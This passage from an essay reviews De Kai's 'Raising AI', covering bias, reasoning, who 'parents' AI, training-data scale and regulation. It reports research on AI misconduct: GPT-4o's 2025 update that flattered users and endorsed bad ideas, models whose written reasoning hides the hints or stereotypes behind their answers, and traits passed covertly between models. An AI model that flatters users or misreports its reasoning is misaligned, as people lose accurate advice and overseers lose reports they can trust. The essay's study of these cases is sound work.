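For people, mindfulness in De Kai's sense means catching a bias before acting on it. At Georgetown he said that behaving responsibly online includes being mindful of what one consumes and how one interacts with it. In Klagenfurt he asked the audience to practise by imagining that the couple in the video belonged to a group they liked, then to a group they disliked, and noticing whether they searched harder for excuses in the first case.

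The psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) tested a very similar exercise. They asked supporters and opponents of the death penalty to evaluate some studies. Telling participants to be fair and unbiased made no difference, but they became less biased when asked whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if its results had favoured the other side. De Kai's exercise is therefore better than general advice to be mindful, which resembles the instruction that failed.

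A more familiar technique is asking people to consider accuracy. Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and colleagues (2021) found that asking Twitter users to rate the accuracy of a single headline slightly improved the quality of the news they shared afterwards. But this would not catch the Tribune story, whose headline was accurate. To catch neginformation, Uncle Mike would have to ask what happened before the clip began or how many other people had taken the vaccine. Busy people seldom ask such questions, and De Kai hopes AI can help here too.

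### A System 2 for machines

De Kai explains the other kind of mindfulness with a distinction popularized by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. System 1 is fast, intuitive thinking, and System 2 is slow, deliberate reasoning. De Kai told Strike Graph's podcast that the rule-based AI of the 1970s and 1980s was all System 2, because it worked through explicit logical steps. Language models learn statistical patterns and answer quickly, which is closer to System 1.

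In the description of one of his talks, De Kai contrasts the consistency and logical validity of an artificial System 2 with the broad knowledge of an artificial System 1. According to *We are the training data* (2025), Mindplex's review of *Raising AI*, the book calls the two systems "thinking" and "feeling" AI and says human-level intelligence needs both, with each making up for what the other lacks.

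Artificial mindfulness would use System 2 to examine System 1. A model shown the beating video might first respond that a mob is attacking two innocent people. A mindful system would detect that the clip starts in the middle of a fight, check whether it would give the same answer if the groups were reversed, and then revise that answer.

In 2025 De Kai thought language models could do little of this. According to Mindplex, he believed they had no belief systems and were limited to "regurgitation, routine, and remixing". Mindplex's reviewer partly disagreed and suspected that human belief systems, too, are mostly feeling.

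### The comparison with neurodivergent people

De Kai often describes this gap by comparing AI to neurodivergent people. On *AI and You*, he talked about seeing AI as "neuro-atypical". The Artificiality Institute's notes for his appearance on its podcast use the phrase "artificial autism" for brilliant pattern matching without reflective thinking. His book repeatedly uses "idiot savant".

The LessWrong reviewer had been considering a similar analogy but objected to De Kai's version. The reviewer calls "idiot savant" outdated and offensive, and says De Kai presents it as widely agreed, without a source, that neurodivergent people are "sorely lacking common sense and emotional intelligence". To the reviewer, this is the kind of gossip about a group that De Kai condemns elsewhere in the book.

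The comparison is also inaccurate. Mark Brosnan and colleagues (2016) found that autistic people relied more on deliberate reasoning and less on intuition than others did. Emily Taylor and colleagues (2022) found no real difference in a larger study. Neither result fits the idea of autism as System 1 without System 2. De Kai's point about language models would be clearer without the mention of autism.

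### How well has his view of AI aged?

His description of language models was already becoming dated when the book came out. In September 2024 OpenAI had released o1, a model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Like De Kai, Antikythera's *Generality* compares a chatbot's immediate answer to System 1 and step-by-step reasoning to System 2. Without the steps, models tend to take the same shortcuts as people.

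De Kai (2025) wrote in *Why AI today is more toddler than Terminator* that the weaknesses of current models were "inevitably going to be addressed shortly".

By late 2026 AI systems were proving major conjectures. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). In October OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, according to the company's *Working with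 academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), and that proof also exists in Lean.

These proofs fit De Kai's two-part design surprisingly well. A language model with broad knowledge searches for the argument, and a program that follows strict logical rules, much like old-fashioned AI, checks it. He had expected "explosive progress" from combining the two approaches. But the models also do much of the deliberate work themselves, so calling them mostly System 1 is no longer accurate.

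Mindfulness requires a model to recognise what influenced its answer and report it honestly, which takes more than skill at reasoning. The proof checker Lean can confirm that each step of a proof follows from the previous ones, but it cannot show why a model favoured one side in a dispute about policing.

Experiments suggest that models often fail to do this. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that language models gave answers in line with social stereotypes but didn't mention the stereotypes in their explanations. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, slipped hints into questions and measured how often reasoning models that used a hint mentioned it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

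Models also show signs of real self-knowledge. Jack Lindsey (2025), also at Anthropic, artificially activated a concept inside a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. That is too unreliable for De Kai's purposes, though newer models may do better.

People are not very good at this either. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair on the far right, but praised its quality and denied that its position had mattered. If AI systems learn from human writing, as De Kai stresses, they have learned from many such explanations.

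Testing a model from outside is therefore safer than relying on what it reports about itself. Researchers can describe the beating video to it twice, swapping the two groups the second time, and compare its answers. This would reveal a bias even if self-examination had missed it. Self-examination would not show what happened in the missing 20 seconds, but the model could search for a longer version of the video and, if it found none, decline to say who was to blame.

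## What does he mean by parenting AI, and are ordinary users the parents?

De Kai says that AI systems imitate what people do, so people raise them by example and everyone who uses AI shares responsibility for how it behaves. Users influence AI, but the companies that build it decide which behaviour it learns from and which results to reward, so the word "parent" fits them better.

His argument runs roughly as follows:

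1. AI systems are neither gods nor slaves, and they are more than tools, because they shape what people think.
2. They learn by imitating people, not by following rules that programmers wrote.
3. What people do in front of them is therefore their training data.
4. The people a child imitates are its parental role models.
5. Everyone who uses AI therefore shares responsibility for its upbringing.

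De Kai describes the change from handwritten rules to machine learning as a shift "from nature to nurture", and he thinks it is dangerous to keep picturing AIs as machines under our control. He told Strike Graph that carburettors don't have creative opinions or influence a whole population. That is true, but a system that learns from examples can still be under someone's control. A spam filter learns from examples, and the company that runs it can retrain it or switch it off.

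De Kai also prefers upbringing to rules because he thinks a rule-based constitution for AI "can't work", as he writes in *Chasing the Mirage of "Ethical" AI*, adapted from his book. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. A self-driving train that must either hit five people or swerve into one breaks this law whatever it does. Most of an AI's choices are also about what to say or show, and the harm from those choices is hard to foresee. Both problems would be as hard for a parent as for a programmer, which De Kai partly concedes when he asks whether readers know what they would teach their own children to do.

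### 800 billion children

De Kai reaches his figure of 800 billion "artificial children" by assuming that each of the world's 8 billion people has at least a hundred AIs, such as "your YouTube AI" and "your Netflix AI". He gives no source for the figure of a hundred. About 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025, according to the International Telecommunication Union, so counting only people online gives a total closer to 600 billion.

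It is also unclear what he counts as one AI. YouTube runs shared models that use each viewer's history to predict what that viewer will watch next, rather than training a separate system for each person. Counting personal profiles could give hundreds of billions of AIs, while counting the trained systems behind them gives far fewer. Each person's example would matter a great deal, as a parent's does, if everyone had a hundred AIs of their own, but it matters very little if billions of people share one YouTube AI.

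He also gives a figure of 225 trillion words for a language model, the square of his 15 million for a child. Llama 3 was trained on far less text than that. Several developers have since published larger totals than Llama 3's, including Alibaba for Qwen3 and Meta for Llama 4 Scout, both in 2025, and the Chinese company Z.ai for GLM-5 in 2026.

| Learner | Words or tokens | Multiple of the child's total |
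|---|---|---|
| Child aged four | 15 million | 1 |
| GLM-5 | 28.5 trillion | 1.9 million |
| Qwen3 | 36 trillion | 2.4 million |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40 trillion | 2.7 million |
| De Kai's figure | 225 trillion | 15 million |

His figure is between five and six times the largest of these, which is acceptable for a rough estimate. But the squaring has no meaning of its own. Betty Hart and Todd Risley (1995) estimated that American children heard between 13 million and 45 million words by the age of four, depending on their families' social class. Starting from 45 million instead of 15 million would make the square nine times as large without any change to the model. Models also learn dozens of languages, computer programming and many facts, which no four-year-old does.

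These totals also weaken the parenting comparison. A parent may speak a large share of the words a small child hears, but someone who wrote 1,000 words online every day for 20 years would produce about 10 million tokens, roughly one part in four million of Qwen3's training text.

### What he asks of users

De Kai's practical advice, which Georgetown University quotes from his book, is mostly about what to click on. He tells readers to click more on stories that explain other cultures or take a contrasting view, and to like or share reasoned, respectful discussion instead of insults and trolling. This is supposed to teach their AIs to be polite and to look for a wider range of opinions. He thinks that users teach AI more through their behaviour than through their instructions, and that someone who asks a chatbot to be fair but then spends the evening sharing insults is teaching AI to insult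 people.

He also hopes that the idea of parenting AI will change users. In a passage quoted by the South China Morning Post, he writes that most adults say having children makes them want to become better versions of themselves. The idea could do some good even if the AI learned nothing, for example by leading people to share fewer insults.

### What he asks of companies and governments

The LessWrong reviewer compares De Kai to an absentee parent who blames the neighbourhood, because he asks least of the people closest to the problem. That may be a fair criticism of the book's emphasis, but it doesn't account for much of what De Kai has said elsewhere.

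While the European Union was still drafting its AI Act, De Kai said in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* that companies should set up a responsible-AI team and involve a top executive besides the head of technology. He said they should also spend part of their AI budget on listing as many unintended consequences as they can, and publish the list alongside their privacy policy. He said that ignorance was no longer an excuse and that companies should be liable for negligence.

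For example, a video service might have to write that ranking by viewing time could favour alarming videos. If harm followed, the list would help a court decide whether the company should have foreseen it. But a company that names a danger and goes ahead anyway creates evidence against itself, so many lists would probably be vague without a legal minimum.

AI developers now publish something similar in their "system cards", which describe the tests and known risks of a new model. Liability law has changed more slowly than De Kai expected. The European Commission dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. A revised EU law on defective products covers software from December 2026, but it deals mainly with injury, damaged property and lost data, not the polarisation that worries him most.

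In the same interview, he praised China for holding technology companies liable without Europe's bureaucracy. He did not mention that China's 2023 rules for generative AI also require services to uphold "core socialist values". This omission is odd because he criticizes algorithmic censorship.

His demands on researchers are more philosophical. In *Should A.I. accelerate?* (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2023), which first ran in the New York Times after OpenAI's leadership crisis, he argued that the kind of AI matters more than the speed of its development. He criticised research on "alignment", which tries to make AI pursue human goals, because people disagree about those goals. Engineers like to give a system an objective function, a formula for the score it should maximise, but he doubts any formula can settle disputes about free speech or equality.

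He therefore wanted researchers to work faster on how AI should act when goals conflict, and companies to be slower to deploy algorithms that show people one conspiracy theory after another. One of his own projects involves an AI that checks facts and rephrases information to reduce readers' implicit biases.

He wants the public to have a say as well. In the book's preface, he calls on society to "co-create meaningful guidelines" for AIs that decide what people see. Elsewhere, he compares technology companies to schools and suggests that readers form something like parent-teacher associations. Ten months after publication, the LessWrong reviewer followed the book's link for joining in and found a sign-up page for De Kai's newsletter that didn't mention such associations.

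### Who controls the upbringing?

The reviewer mainly objects that being imitated does not make someone a parent, since children also copy siblings, classmates and neighbours. A parent takes responsibility for a child, controls its early surroundings and helps form its values before it goes out into the world, and users can do none of this for an AI. The reviewer would call the engineers who train a model its early parents, and the companies that deploy it its later parents. Users would be the community it moves through, and regulators would be the child protection service.

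De Kai's words fit this scheme fairly well. He ends his preface by saying that it takes a village, and being part of a village is different from being a parent. At Georgetown he told the machine-learning specialists in the audience, "We control the training data." They do control it, because they choose what to collect and what to discard, while most of the other people in the hall only supply it.

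He does not seem to have answered the objection directly. The recent newsletter issues listed in Reletter's *Raising AI by De Kai* have titles about a papal encyclical, the "transformer bubble" and the mirage of ethical AI, not about who the parents are. His closest reply is his remark that guardrails leave people as the role models. The remark has some force, because even strict parents cannot stop a child from learning from the neighbours. How much an AI learns from its users depends on how their behaviour reaches it.

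Users have the most direct influence over their personal feeds, but it is weaker than De Kai's advice implies. For Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky tested YouTube's controls with data from nearly 23,000 volunteers. Telling YouTube not to recommend a channel prevented 43 per cent of unwanted recommendations, and pressing "Dislike" prevented only 12 per cent. Clicking on different videos may work better, since feeds rely heavily on what people watch.

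Mindplex's reviewer argues that a like also affects other people, because a system that learns what one person enjoys will amplify it for everyone else. The LessWrong reviewer, by contrast, argues that one user has almost no influence on the algorithm at scale. Both can be right, because likes that hardly matter individually can add up to a large effect when there are a billion of them.

But the company still decides how much a like counts, and it can improve the feed without users behaving any better. In *Five points for anger, one for a "like"* (2021), Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of the Washington Post reported that from 2017 Facebook's ranking counted an angry-face reaction as five likes. Facebook later cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, and its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and violent content without becoming less active.

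In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal that kept flattery in check.

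The model is a very good example for De Kai of an AI that seeks approval. Users had taught it to flatter them, though probably few meant to. But OpenAI had chosen to reward the model for getting their approval, and it released the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Unlike a parent, OpenAI could also undo the lesson within days.

Conversations can also become training data. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), Jennifer King, Kevin Klyman and colleagues examined the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, though some let users opt out. Companies usually treat business customers differently.

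Being polite to a chatbot can therefore affect later models, but only if a developer selects that chat for training. The model does not change during the conversation. When Justin Beals introduced De Kai on Strike Graph's podcast in June 2025, he read out a reply from Claude claiming that every conversation taught it something about human values. Anthropic did not normally train on consumers' chats at the time. It began asking them for permission to do so that August.

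What people write about AI can influence how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues trained small language models on differing amounts of text about AI. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of misaligned answers from 45 to 9 per cent, while adding documents about badly behaved ones raised it. This is good evidence for De Kai's claim that AIs pick up the culture around them, but the researchers generated the extra documents themselves and decided how many to include.

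Developers also discard most of what the public writes. To make FineWeb-Edu, an open collection of educational web pages, Guilherme Penedo and colleagues (2024) threw out about 92 per cent of a larger collection. Authors and publishers can also object to the use of their work. On the copyright page of *Raising AI*, the publisher forbids anyone to use the book to train AI systems, though De Kai may not share that wish. If careful writers hold their work back, models will learn more from everyone else.

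Developers can then change what a model has learned from the public. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic experimented on older Claude models. After they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, it almost stopped misbehaving in a test of fictional dilemmas. Stories about AIs acting well also helped, as did documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training the model on cases like the test's raised its test score but did not improve its results in separate audits.

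The result fits the idea of upbringing, since teaching with reasons and stories worked more broadly than drill. It also qualifies De Kai's dismissal of constitutions. He is right that nobody can hardwire ethical laws into a learning system, but a developer can teach it written principles, and doing so seems to help. However, Anthropic's staff, rather than its users, chose the lessons.

### The last generation of human parents

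At Georgetown, De Kai claimed that AIs will soon bring up other AIs, which would make this the last generation of human parents. The podcast The AI Download also lists this claim among the subjects of its interview with him.

The change has already begun. Penedo and colleagues used a language model to rate sample web pages, then trained a smaller program on those ratings to select which pages to keep. Other developers train new models on text that older models wrote.

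Traits can pass between models in ways that are hard to notice. In *Subliminal Learning*, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues (2025) made a model prefer owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those sequences also came to prefer owls, although there were no references to owls in them. This worked when both models started from the same base model. If harmful habits spread in the same way, De Kai is right to want good behaviour in place early.

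But "last" is too strong. People still choose which model teaches the next, write the principles it should follow and test the result. They can discard a model and start again. The claim also fits badly with his appeal to the public, because the more AIs teach one another in laboratories, the more depends on the people who run them.

Chirag Shah, whose book has the same title as De Kai's, bases his proposal on how parents usually hand over control gradually. He wants strict rules while an AI's abilities are narrow, then explanation and negotiation, and finally partnership once it surpasses people in some areas. Someone must have the authority to decide when each stage begins, and ordinary users do not have it.

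### Merging with the children

De Kai would rather see humans merge with the AIs they raise than part from them. He told Strike Graph that he argued for this in the Puerto Rico debate largely by ruling out the alternatives. In his view, nobody wants humanity to die out, living as pets or zoo animals seems unambitious, and uploading a mind looks like killing a person and then running a simulation of their brain.

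That leaves merging, which he thinks has already begun. He used to remember phone numbers and now stores them in his phone, which frees his mind for other things. He expects people to move on to smart glasses and perhaps later to implants, though he says they should keep exercising their minds as they do their bodies.

The argument works only if those four futures are the only ones, but people might instead keep AI separate and limit what it may do. De Kai answers that people who refuse to merge with AI may end up like communities that keep to 19th-century customs, and eventually more or less as pets. That would put heavy pressure on people to accept implants. He has also said that a handful of people should not decide humanity's future with AI.

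Merging with AI fits the parenting comparison only in part. People would have even more reason to care about an AI's character if it were connected to their brains. But parents raise children to live separate lives, and a merged AI would have no separate life. De Kai's examples of merging, such as phones, maps and artificial hips, are also tools, and elsewhere he rejects comparing AI to tools. An implant would raise the question of control again, because its maker might be able to retrain it overnight, as OpenAI could with GPT-4o, while the person with the implant could not.
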